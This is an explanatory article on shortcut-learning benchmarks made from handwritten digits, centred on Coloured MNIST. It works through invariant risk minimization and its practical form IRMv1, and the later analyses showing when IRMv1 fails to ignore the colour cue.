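# Coloured MNIST and other shortcut tasks built from handwritten digits

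## How a shortcut task is built from handwritten digits

A shortcut task is a small, artificial image-classification problem to which researchers deliberately add an easy but misleading cue. The cue usually predicts the correct label during training, but researchers remove or reverse that connection at test time. Accuracy then drops for a classifier that learned the cue but not for one that learned the intended task.

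These tasks model a problem that arises with photographs. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a collection in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error on it by classifying the landscape instead of the animal, and then it fails on a cow on a beach. In a real photo collection, it is hard to measure how often the background matches the animal and harder still to change the background without altering the animal, but a few lines of code can do both with handwritten digits.

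### The two stock datasets

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing one handwritten digit from 0 to 9. The images are 28 × 28 grids of grey levels, with no colour. Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits, and no writer appears in both the training and the test set. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists error rates for many methods. A linear classifier, one of the simplest methods, gets 12% of the test digits wrong, a convolutional network from 1998 gets 0.95% wrong, and a committee of 35 such networks from 2012 gets 0.23% wrong. So when a modern network fails on a shortcut version of MNIST, the reason is probably not that it cannot read digits.

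CIFAR-10 is the usual next step up in difficulty. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Alex Krizhevsky, one of its three creators, gives a baseline error of 18% for a convolutional network, or 11% with data augmentation (also training on altered copies of the images). Newer networks make far fewer errors, but the photographs remain harder to classify than the digits. Designers of shortcut tasks use this difference, mostly by combining a CIFAR-10 photograph, as the hard part of an image, with something simpler as the easy part.

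### The recipe

Nearly all the tasks follow the same five steps.

1. Choose the labels. The ten digits can stay as ten classes, or the designer merges them into two, typically 0–4 against 5–9. Some designers also flip a share of the labels at random, so that even a perfect reader of digits gets some answers wrong.
2. Choose a cue with one value per class, such as ten background colours for ten digits, or red and green for two classes.
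3. For each training image, make a random draw. With probability ρ the image receives the cue value that belongs to its label. Otherwise it receives one of the other values.
4. Put the cue into the picture. For a red digit on black, this means copying the grey levels into the red channel of a colour image and leaving green and blue at zero.
5. Build the test set from digits that were not in the training set, by the same procedure but with a different probability.

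The cue can be something other than colour. Müller and Berens (2026) used the thickness of the handwriting in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small greyscale pictures of clothing onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds and compared a coloured square in the corner, a background that matches the class and a tint over the whole image as cues. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such constructions "decoy datasets" and lists versions made from MNIST, the clothing pictures and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

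The cue strength ρ is the probability that the cue matches the label. Its neutral value, at which the cue carries no information about the label, depends on the number of classes. With two classes it is 0.5. With ten it is 0.1, as Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) note for their ten-colour task in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*. Papers define ρ differently. Bahng and colleagues use it for the probability of a match, but *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses it for the probability of a mismatch, so a ρ of 0.01 in that paper is a cue strength of 0.99. Arjovsky and colleagues also state the mismatch probability, but use a different letter.

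### One hundred images

Suppose a training set contains 100 digits, half of them 0–4 and half 5–9. The designer pairs green with the low digits and red with the high ones, and sets the cue strength to 0.9. If the colour draws exactly match their expected proportions, the set looks like this.

| Label | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 45 | 5 |
| 5–9 | 5 | 45 |

The shape of the digit is the core feature, the part of the image that is meant to decide the label. Colour is the shortcut cue, which predicts the label here although the task is not about colour. The ten images off the diagonal are the counterexamples, the only evidence in the training set against the rule "green means low". A stronger cue leaves fewer counterexamples. In the full MNIST training set, a cue strength of 0.9 leaves 6,000, 0.99 leaves 600 and 0.999 leaves 60.

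Papers also call a shortcut cue a "spurious feature", a "bias" or a "confounder", and a counterexample a "bias-conflicting" example. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature. One candidate definition, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), counts a feature as spurious if in training it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it carries none. This definition fits tasks with randomly flipped labels but not the hundred images above, where the digit fully determines the label and colour adds no information. Bahng and colleagues use a working criterion that covers both cases. They call a cue a bias if it correlates with the label but changing it would not change the label, as when a 7 is painted green.

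Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it looks for the model parameters θ that make the average error smallest:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ loss(model_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The ERM formula does not specify which feature to use. On the hundred images, the colour rule makes ten mistakes and the digit rule makes none, yet ERM often does not settle on the digit. A large network can also reach zero training error by using colour for the 90 easy images and memorising the ten counterexamples individually, and the average error is the same for both solutions. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports results consistent with this on photographs. Its ERM networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the rarest combinations of label and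 cue, but did badly on new images of those combinations. Flipped labels favour the cue further. If a quarter of the labels are random flips of what the digit implies, the digit rule gets only about 75 of the hundred right and the colour rule gets 90, so relying on colour gives a lower training error than relying on the digit.

Some tasks also divide the training data into environments, which are batches with their own cue strengths that the learner receives separately. If a second batch of 100 images has a cue strength of 0.8, the colour rule scores 90 in one batch and 80 in the other, while the digit rule scores the same in both. This difference suggests that colour is unreliable. ERM loses that information because it pools the batches into one set of 200 images, in which colour is right 170 times. Arjovsky and colleagues designed their alternative, invariant risk minimization, to use the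 difference between environments. They also criticize machine learning's habit of discarding such information, and give MNIST as an example. Its makers deliberately mixed digits written by census workers and students so that the training and test sets would look alike, which hides any differences between the two sources.

### Three ways of testing

A test set built by the recipe needs its own cue strength, and there are three common choices.

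In a same-strength test, colour matches the label as often as it did in training, as happens when a dataset is split at random. In a cue-neutral test, which most papers call "unbiased", the designer assigns colour independently of the label. In a reversed test, colour usually matches the wrong label. In the two-class example, colour then matches the correct label in 10% of the images instead of 90%.

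The table shows the scores four hypothetical classifiers would get on the two-class task with clean labels. The last column is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups of test images, split by label and cue.

| Classifier | Same-strength | Cue-neutral | Reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the colour | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Uses only the digit, perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
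| Follows colour on half the images, reads the digit on the rest | 95% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| Uses only the digit, and misreads a quarter of each group | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The same-strength column is nearly useless for detecting the shortcut, because the pure colour classifier scores well above the mediocre digit reader there, although only the digit reader has learned anything about digits. Dembinsky and colleagues saw the corresponding pattern in trained networks. As they raised the cue strength, accuracy rose on their same-strength test and fell on the cue-neutral test, most sharply for the corner patch and the colour tint. They warn that a method that weakens the shortcut may therefore score lower on the same-strength test, and that this should not be read as a simple failure.

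A cue-neutral score is better but still ambiguous on its own. A classifier that follows colour on half the images and reads the digit correctly on the rest gets 75%, and so does one that ignores colour and reads 75% of the digits correctly. The change in score between tests distinguishes them. If a classifier follows the cue on a fraction q of images and reads the digit correctly on the others, its accuracy is 1 − q(1 − a), where a is the share of test images whose cue matches the label. Between the same-strength and reversed tests, a falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so accuracy falls by 0.8q. A drop of 40 points then means that colour decided about half the answers. This estimate is rough because real networks do not divide their images so cleanly, but a classifier that uses the cue much is unlikely to show no drop.

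If a classifier scores well below 50% on the reversed test with two balanced classes, it must be using a cue that now points to the wrong class, since guessing would give about 50%. A high reversed score is good evidence that the classifier reads the digits only if its same-strength or cue-neutral score is also decent, because a classifier that always answered the opposite of what the colour indicated in training would score 90% on the reversed test without using the digit's shape.

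With ten classes, a colour-only classifier trained at a cue strength of 0.9 still scores 90% on the same-strength test, but falls to 10%, the level of guessing, on the cue-neutral test. "Reversed" also no longer has an obvious meaning, because each digit has nine wrong colours instead of one; if the designer never allows a match, the colour-only classifier scores zero. This is probably why reversed tests tend to appear with two-class tasks, as in Arjovsky and colleagues, and cue-neutral tests with larger ones. Bahng and colleagues used ten classes, and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) used five.

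Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the mix of groups in the test set. On the bird photographs of Sagawa and colleagues, an ERM network had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, a problem the average alone would not reveal. The measure is noisy, however, when there are many groups, because each has few test images. Ten digits and ten colours make 100 groups, so the 10,000 MNIST test images leave about 100 per group. A classifier whose true accuracy is 98% in every group would then score about 94% on its worst group by chance.

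### What the designer controls

Researchers accept these artificial pictures because, unlike with most photographs, they know what the cue is, can set its strength to any value, and can change it without changing the digit.

Researchers can set the strength of the cue, so they can test a method at a range of strengths and find where it stops working. *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (2023) varies one parameter from 0.5, where training and test data have the same distribution, to 1.0, where every training image has the matching cue and every test image has the wrong one. A single photographic dataset does not allow this test, because its cue strength is fixed and unknown.

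Changing the cue separately from the object allows further checks. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on greyscale copies of their coloured digits, which gives a reference score for a model that cannot use colour. Dembinsky and colleagues tested their trained networks on pictures containing only the object or only the cue, and took the difference between the two accuracies as a direct measure of reliance on the cue. The cue cannot always be fully separated from the object. Masking everything outside the object removes a patch in the corner, but it leaves the part of a whole-image tint that covers the object. The training method that relied on such masking helped less against the tint than against the patch.

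Similar control over photographs takes a lot of work or isn't feasible. Sagawa and colleagues placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto separate photographs of water and land, and their smallest training group, waterbirds on land, still had only 56 of 4,795 images. Bahng and colleagues note that removing the bias from a set of frogs in swamps and birds in the sky would mean finding or generating rare photographs, both of which are expensive. For ImageNet, they used an algorithm to cluster the images by texture and treated the cluster as a substitute for the cue. An ordinary network scored 90.8% on the usual test and 88.8% when every sufficiently common combination of texture and class counted equally. The two-point gap may mean that the network hardly relies on texture, or that the clusters represent texture poorly. The second explanation doesn't apply to coloured digits, because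 the designer assigned the cue.

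## Coloured MNIST: two colours, noisy labels and a reversed test

Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST in 2019 to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), their alternative to ordinary training. They needed a task where they knew the right feature and ordinary training would rely on the wrong one. It soon became a standard first test for other methods. For example, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, tried their training method on it before moving to photographs.

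### The construction

The task has two classes and two colours. Arjovsky and colleagues made three environments from MNIST, two for training and one for testing, and processed every image in four steps.

1. Give the image a preliminary label based on its digit: 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
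3. Set a colour bit equal to the final label, then flip the bit with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test.
4. Colour the digit red if the bit is 1 and green if it is 0.

The cue strength is therefore 0.8 and 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the test, which makes this a reversed test.

Step 3 bases the colour on the final label, after the random flip. For example, a handwritten 3 in the second training environment has the preliminary label 0. If the flip changes that label to 1, the 3 is red with probability 0.9. Its shape gives no sign of the flip, but its colour usually does, so colour carries information about the label that even a perfect digit classifier could not get from shape.

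The task would be much easier if the designers had coloured the images by the preliminary label instead of the final one. Colour would then be a noisy copy of the digit's class, matching the final label in only 65% of the images in the first environment and 70% in the second. A network that can recognise the digit would gain nothing from also using colour, so ordinary training would do little to encourage its use.

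The table shows what the actual construction gives for 10,000 training images, half from each environment, if the random draws match their expected proportions. "Digit matches" means the digit's class (low or high) is the same as the final label.

| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matches the label | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Digit does not match | 2,125 | 375 |

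Of every 10,000 training images, the digit matches the label in 7,500 and the colour in 8,500. The two point to different labels in 3,250 images, where the colour is right 2,125 times and the digit 1,125 times. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the colour, so using the digit as well doesn't raise the best possible training accuracy above the 85% that colour gives alone.

### The ceilings and the reported results

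Step 2 flips labels with the same probability in every environment, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy in any of them. A classifier that uses only the colour rule learned in training averages 85% in the training environments and 10% in the reversed test. The table compares these figures with the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues report, given as means and standard deviations over ten runs.

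| Classifier | Training environments | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Digit only, read perfectly (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |

The ERM network's scores are close to the pure colour classifier's but differ in both columns. Its training accuracy is 2.4 points above the 85% ceiling. No rule that carries over to new images can exceed that ceiling, because the remaining errors are random flips, so the network has probably memorised some training images.

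The network scores 17.1% in the reversed test, 7.1 points above the 10% of a pure colour classifier. This is probably because, in training, the colour is right in only about 65% of the cases where it disagrees with the digit, which leaves an imperfectly trained network with low confidence and some errors. In the reversed test, digit and colour disagree on 70% of the images, and the digit is nearly always right on those. The network would only need to follow the digit on about 11% of them to reach 17.1%.

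The IRM network loses only 3.9 points between training and test, against 70.3 for ERM, so colour has little influence on its answers. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the greyscale network does only slightly better, but it scores 6.1 points higher on the test, where guessing gives 50% and a perfect digit reader would get 75%. Because a quarter of the labels are flipped, misreading a digit turns a right answer into a wrong one three times out of four and a wrong answer into a right one the fourth time. Each 1% of digits misread therefore lowers accuracy by only half a point on average. A network that ignores colour must classify about 96% of the digits correctly as low or high to match the greyscale network's 73.0%, but only about 84% to match IRM's 66.9%. IRM therefore removed most of the reliance on colour but reads digits noticeably less accurately, unless the missing points come from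 some leftover use of colour.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) describe the set-up in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* The images are reduced to 14 × 14 pixels with a red and a green channel, and a small fully connected network turns each image into a single number, whose sign gives the class. Training takes 501 steps, each on the full training data. The paper also points out that the random search for IRM's hyperparameters used accuracy in the test environment, an advantage that ERM did not have.

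### Why 75% is the target

ERM does better than IRM on the training task, and nothing in the training data shows that colour is the wrong feature. Whether 75% accuracy is the right target depends on the environments in which the classifier might later be used.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition under which the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance across environments. An invariant feature is one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Roughly, the condition is that for every possible environment there is another possible one, a modified version of the first, in which the rest of the image gives no information about the label beyond what the invariant feature gives. Their example is a dog photographed on grass. A photographer could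 reproduce the same wind and light in a studio and photograph the dog in front of a green screen, where the background no longer helps predict the label.

If a Coloured MNIST environment assigns colour by coin toss, no classifier can exceed 75% accuracy there, because only the digit is informative and it predicts the label 75% of the time. A classifier that reads the digit perfectly and ignores colour gets 75% in every environment, so no other classifier has better worst-case accuracy across environments.

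The argument for preferring the digit fails if the range of environments is narrow. If colour errors could only lie between 0.1 and 0.2, as in training, the colour classifier would never score below 80%, and preferring the digit would be a mistake. Koyama and Yamaguchi similarly argue that if every photograph shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background is worth using. The digit is the right answer in Coloured MNIST because the designers included an environment where colour fails. A learner has to infer that such an environment is possible from the difference between colour's accuracies in the two training environments, 0.8 and 0.9.

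### Invariant risk minimization

Weighting the two training environments differently does not stop ERM from relying on colour in Coloured MNIST. Every weighted mixture of the two has a colour error between 0.1 and 0.2, which is below the digit's 0.25, so colour remains the better predictor. Minimising the error in whichever environment is worse does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, this amounts to reweighting, because the solution is also a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of some weighted average of the environments' errors.

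IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues call the combination invariant if the same w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that any feature value that occurs in all the environments has the same average label in each.

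The definition can be checked by hand on Coloured MNIST. The table lists what Φ might keep and how often the resulting prediction matches the label in each training environment.

| What Φ keeps | How often | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | the label matches the colour | 80% | 90% |
| Digit class | the label matches the digit | 75% | 75% |
| Both, when they agree | the label matches both | 92.3% | 96.4% |
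| Both, when they disagree | the label matches the colour | 57.1% | 75.0% |
| Nothing | the label is 1 | 50% | 50% |

If Φ keeps only the colour, the best classifier on top of it should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second. No single w is best in both, so the representation isn't invariant. The same holds if Φ keeps both colour and digit. A representation that keeps only the digit class is invariant, and so is one that keeps nothing. Kamath and colleagues checked every possible representation of the two features and found a third invariant one, which keeps only whether digit and colour agree. It is useless for predicting the label, because low digits in green and high digits in red both count as agreement, and the label is then 0 or 1 equally often.

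Invariance alone therefore doesn't single out the digit, and IRM combines it with low error. In the notation of Arjovsky and colleagues, with Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

The second line rules out colour. Of the representations that remain, the digit class has the lowest error, so it is the solution.

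### From IRM to IRMv1

This problem is hard to solve when the model is a neural network, because checking the constraint for one candidate Φ requires training the best classifier for each environment, and training them all again whenever Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the problem with a practical version, IRMv1, in three steps.

Invariant Risk Minimization turns the constraint that w be the best classifier in every environment into a penalty, which is zero if w is the best classifier in an environment and grows as w gets worse. The distance between w and the best classifier for that environment works badly as a penalty. In a small regression example, as the representation's dependence on the shortcut varied, this distance jumped at exactly the point where the dependence vanished, which is the solution training should find, and it fell towards zero as the dependence became very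 large. The paper instead measures how far w is from satisfying the equations that define the best classifier. This quantity changes smoothly and is smallest where the dependence vanishes.

Arjovsky and colleagues' second change was to fix w in advance and train only Φ. Otherwise, training could have lowered the penalty without changing the predictions, by shrinking Φ and increasing w by the same factor.

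Finally they reduced w to a single number, 1.0. They prove that this loses nothing when both Φ and w are linear, and they use it for neural networks too. Φ is now the whole network, and w is a dummy multiplier on its output:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient ∇w taken at w = 1.0

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The gradient in the second term is the rate at which the loss in environment e changes when all the network's outputs are scaled up slightly. If the gradient is zero, a slight rescaling would not reduce the loss in that environment. If it is negative, the network should be more confident there, and if it is positive, less confident. A network that relies on colour should be more confident in the environment where colour is more reliable, so the two gradients cannot both be zero and the penalty is positive. The factor λ sets the weight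 of the penalty, and with λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

IRMv1 is easy to add to existing training code, since the penalty needs only one extra derivative per environment. It is also weaker than IRM, because it checks only whether a rescaling would help, while IRM compares w with every other classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues saw the risk. They note that a network whose output is always zero has no penalty, since multiplying zero changes nothing, even where it isn't invariant in the full sense. The ordinary loss term rules that network out, but they left open whether other non-invariant networks could get past both terms. (Kamath and colleagues later found some, in versions of the task with less label noise.)

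The theory also does not cover this experiment, which uses two training environments and a nonlinear network. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, for linear models only, that invariance across training environments extends to unseen ones, and the proof requires a number of environments that grows with the size of the problem. They attribute the success with only two environments to the problem itself, and suggest that on some tasks only the right representation can look the same in two different environments.

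### The two-bit model

Kamath and colleagues reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit X₁ equals Y with probability 0.75 and −Y otherwise. The colour bit X₂ equals Y with probability 0.8 in the first training environment, 0.9 in the second and 0.1 in the test. The original construction starts from the digit and sometimes flips the label, but the resulting proportions are the same. The two-bit model represents a network that reads digits perfectly and has unlimited data, so any failure in it comes from the training objective.

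They mostly use the squared loss, ½(f − Y)², where f is the prediction. With this loss the best prediction for a group of examples is their average label, so the ERM solution follows from four averages over the pooled training data, in which colour matches the label 85% of the time. Suppose digit and colour are both +1. The label is +1 if both are correct, in proportion 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, and −1 if both are wrong, in proportion 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The average label is

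(0.6375 − 0.0375) / (0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.8889.

If the digit is +1 and the colour −1, the label is +1 in proportion 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 and −1 in proportion 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, which gives

(0.1125 − 0.2125) / (0.1125 + 0.2125) = −0.3077.

The other two cases are mirror images.

| ERM prediction | Colour +1 | Colour −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit +1 | 0.8889 | −0.3077 |
| Digit −1 | 0.3077 | −0.8889 |

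Each column has a single sign, so the predicted class always follows the colour. The digit affects only the size of the prediction, which is larger when the digit agrees with the colour. This fits the earlier guess about why a real ERM network sometimes follows the digit, since −0.3077 is close enough to zero for a moderate training error to change its sign.

IRM gives 0.5 for a high digit and −0.5 for a low one, whatever the colour, because the average label given a digit of +1 is 0.75 − 0.25. Its loss is 0.375 in every environment. In training, ERM does much better, with 0.269 in the first environment and 0.167 in the second. In the reversed test, ERM's loss comes from these four groups:

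| Digit bit | Colour bit | Share of test images | ERM loss in the group | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7.5% | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Right | Wrong | 67.5% | 0.855 | 0.577 |
| Wrong | Right | 2.5% | 0.240 | 0.006 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 22.5% | 1.784 | 0.401 |

Kamath and colleagues report a total loss of 0.985 for ERM. That is more than twice IRM's loss and nearly twice the 0.5 that a model would get by always predicting zero, which favours neither class. Most of this loss comes from images where the digit indicates the correct label but ERM follows the misleading colour. Another two fifths comes from the 22.5% of images where the digit and the colour both indicate the wrong label, because ERM is confidently wrong on them.

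IRMv1 penalizes the gradient for the dummy multiplier, which in the same model is the average of f² minus the average of f·Y. For the ERM solution, this gradient is about +0.042 in the first environment and −0.042 in the second, so the predictions are slightly too confident in the first and not confident enough in the second. For the digit rule, it is exactly zero in both.

The ERM penalty is tiny because these gradients are squared. Summed over the two environments, it is about 0.0036, while the digit rule's ordinary loss is about 0.314 higher than ERM's. So λ has to exceed roughly 87 before the digit rule has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM solution. The search that Kamath and colleagues describe fits this calculation, although the original experiments may have used a different loss. The search kept λ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps, when training is practically ERM, and then raised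 it to a value between 100 and a million.

It remains to show that no other solution has a penalty of zero. The calculation is short, and Kamath and colleagues credit it to Léon Bottou, one of IRM's creators. Write the prediction as f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, a form that covers both the ERM solution and the digit rule. Let b be the average of X₂·Y, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The gradient is zero if

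w₁² + w₂² + w₁w₂b = 0.5w₁ + w₂b.

The equation has to hold for both values of b. Subtracting one version from the other leaves w₁w₂ = w₂, so either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1. Setting w₁ = 1 gives w₂² = −0.5, which is impossible, so w₂ must be 0 and the prediction ignores colour. Then w₁ is either 0 or 0.5. With w₁ = 0 the prediction is always zero and the loss is 0.5. With w₁ = 0.5 we get the digit rule, which has a loss of 0.375 and is the solution that minimising IRMv1 gives when λ is very large.

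Two environments are therefore enough here, and Kamath and colleagues prove that any two with different colour errors would also be enough. But this result depends on the label noise. If labels are flipped with a probability below about 0.146, the case that was impossible above has real solutions that use colour.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on the original task with the squared loss. Across 100 repetitions with random hyperparameters, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, although it didn't quite match the best invariant predictor. Real images, finite data and imperfect optimisation make IRMv1 worse, but in this setting they don't reverse the ranking that the two-bit model predicts.

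### Two concessions

Arjovsky and colleagues were open about two limits of their own experiment.

The IRM network was only approximately invariant. To check this, Arjovsky and colleagues grouped images by the network's output and plotted the share with label 1 in each group, with a separate curve for each environment. The curves would coincide for a perfectly invariant network. The IRM curves were closer together than the ERM curves but diverged at the extremes, where the network was most confident. They suspect that too few images fall there to estimate the small differences between the training environments, which would be a problem for any method. They also observe that a linear classifier on top could not always produce the shape of the curves, and suggest that a penalty allowing for nonlinear classifiers might help.

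Second, solving Coloured MNIST may not require IRM. IRM requires that the label have the same distribution in every environment, given the features. An older family of methods, conditional domain adaptation, requires that the features have the same distribution in every environment, given the label. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that these methods could in principle solve the task equally well. Among images with label 1, 80% are red in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so this requirement would rule out colour as a feature. The share of high digits among them is 75% in both environments, so the methods could still use the digit.

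This works because both environments contain the same mix of digits and labels. Suppose instead that half of the digits were high in the first environment and 80% in the second. A high digit would still have label 1 three times out of four in both, so IRM would keep the digit as a feature. But among images with label 1, the share of high digits would be 75% in the first environment and about 92% in the second, so a method that matches features given the label would reject the feature it is supposed to find. Arjovsky and colleagues argue in an appendix that such failures generally occur when only the mix of inputs changes between environments. This is a general argument for IRM, but Coloured MNIST doesn't test it because both environments have the same mix of digits.

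## Whether invariant risk minimization solved Coloured MNIST

IRM's 66.9% accuracy on the reversed test depended on Arjovsky and colleagues flipping a quarter of the labels and using the test environment to tune IRM. Kamath and colleagues changed the fraction of flipped labels and found that the practical form of IRM can then rely on colour more than ERM does. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tuned without the test environment in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, IRM's lead over ERM disappeared.

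### A task with cleaner labels

Kamath and colleagues lowered the label noise in their two-bit model from 0.25 to 0.1 and set the colour errors of the two training environments to 0.2 and 0.25. This task looks easier because the digit now matches the label 90% of the time and colour only 80% or 75%, so even ERM should rely mainly on the digit.

They compared ERM with full IRM and with linear IRM, which keeps only IRMv1's rescaling check. IRMv1 becomes linear IRM as the penalty weight λ grows without limit. The table gives the predictions for images with a digit bit of +1 (predictions for the other images mirror these) and the resulting squared losses.

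| Predictor | Output, colour +1 | Output, colour −1 | Loss, colour error 0.2 | Loss, colour error 0.25 | Loss, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM ignores colour and has the same loss in every environment. Linear IRM's output depends more on colour than ERM's does, and its loss on the reversed test is higher. Kamath and colleagues also followed the IRMv1 solution as λ increased and found that its reliance on colour grew steadily from the ERM level to the linear IRM level, so here a heavier penalty strengthened the shortcut it was meant to remove.

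However, in the two-bit model the failure affects only confidence. All three predictors choose the class that the digit indicates, so they are right 90% of the time in every environment, including the reversed one. The difference in confidence could still matter for a real network, which misreads some digits and has limited data, because an output of 0.29 is much easier to push to the wrong side of zero than 0.8.

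### Why the linear condition lets colour through

Full IRM compares each output with the average label of the images that receive it. A short calculation from the two-bit model shows that linear IRM fails this comparison.

| Images with a digit bit of +1 | Linear IRM output | Average label, colour error 0.2 | Average label, colour error 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
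| Colour −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The outputs are slightly too high where digit and colour agree, and much too low where they disagree. Adjusting the two outputs separately would mean lowering the first and raising the second, by different amounts in each environment, but a single multiplier has to move both in the same direction. In the first environment, digit and colour agree on 74% of the images, and shrinking the outputs would help there at a rate of 0.74 × 0.956 × 0.010, or about 0.007. On the other 26%, shrinking would hurt at a rate of 0.26 × 0.294 × 0.090, also about 0.007. The two effects cancel, and they cancel again in the second environment, at about 0.018 each, so the penalty is zero in both.

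Bottou's calculation also covers other levels of label noise. Let a be 1 minus twice the label noise, and let w₁ and w₂ again be the weights on the digit and the colour. Apart from the digit rule and the zero predictor, the linear condition then has two more solutions:

w₁ = 1/(2a), w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

With noise of 0.1, a is 0.8, and the formula gives w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = ±0.331. The positive root is the linear IRM predictor in the tables, and the negative root gives colour a negative weight. Neither solution exists in the task that Arjovsky and colleagues built, because its noise of 0.25 is above the 0.146 threshold.

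### Why more environments do not help

Kamath and colleagues prove that adding training environments cannot rule out the extra solutions as long as the label noise stays the same. For any fixed predictor, the gradient in the penalty is a straight-line function of the environment's colour error. A straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere, so a predictor that satisfies the linear condition in two environments satisfies it in all of them. This includes the reversed test, where linear IRM's predictor would satisfy the condition even though its loss would be more than twice that of the digit rule.

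Extra environments can only change which of the four solutions has the lowest average loss. The digit rule's loss is 0.18 in every environment. The colour-following solution's loss is 0.25 − 0.165b, where b is 1 minus twice the colour error. This is below 0.18 for colour errors up to about 0.28, so linear IRM chooses the same wrong solution however many training environments in that range it is given. The digit rule has the lowest average loss only if the average colour error across the training environments is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Above that, the solution that goes against the colour has the lowest loss. A designer would therefore have to supply environments in which colour is, on average, a fairly poor predictor, and ERM would then gain little from using colour either.

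Kamath and colleagues found the same problem with the logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, at label noise of 0.05 and colour errors of 0.1 and 0.2. The digit rule gives its predicted label a probability of 95% on every image, while the extra solution gives about 99% where digit and colour agree and about 71% where they disagree. The failure requires cleaner labels than with the squared loss, though, with noise below about 0.077.

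Full IRM avoids these problems, but it has a different weakness when a task contains more than one invariant feature. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two features, each of which has a fixed relation to the label. The best predictor from the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The loss of the best predictor from the second feature varies, because that feature takes an uninformative value more often in some environments than in others. If the second predictor has the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM chooses it, although in the worst environment it does no better than always predicting zero. Coloured MNIST cannot show this weakness because it has only one useful invariant feature.

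### The same failure in trained networks

In Kamath and colleagues' 100 network runs with random hyperparameters, IRMv1 beat ERM on the original task. When they repeated the experiment with label noise of 0.1, the two methods did about equally well, although under the two-bit model IRMv1 should have done worse.

One reason may be that a fully connected network receives digit and colour mixed in the same pixels, while the two-bit model receives them as separate, clear inputs. Kamath and colleagues tested this with a network in which one branch reduces a greyscale copy of the image to a single number, another reduces the colour to a single number, and a small final layer combines the two. With this network, IRMv1's failure relative to ERM became more apparent.

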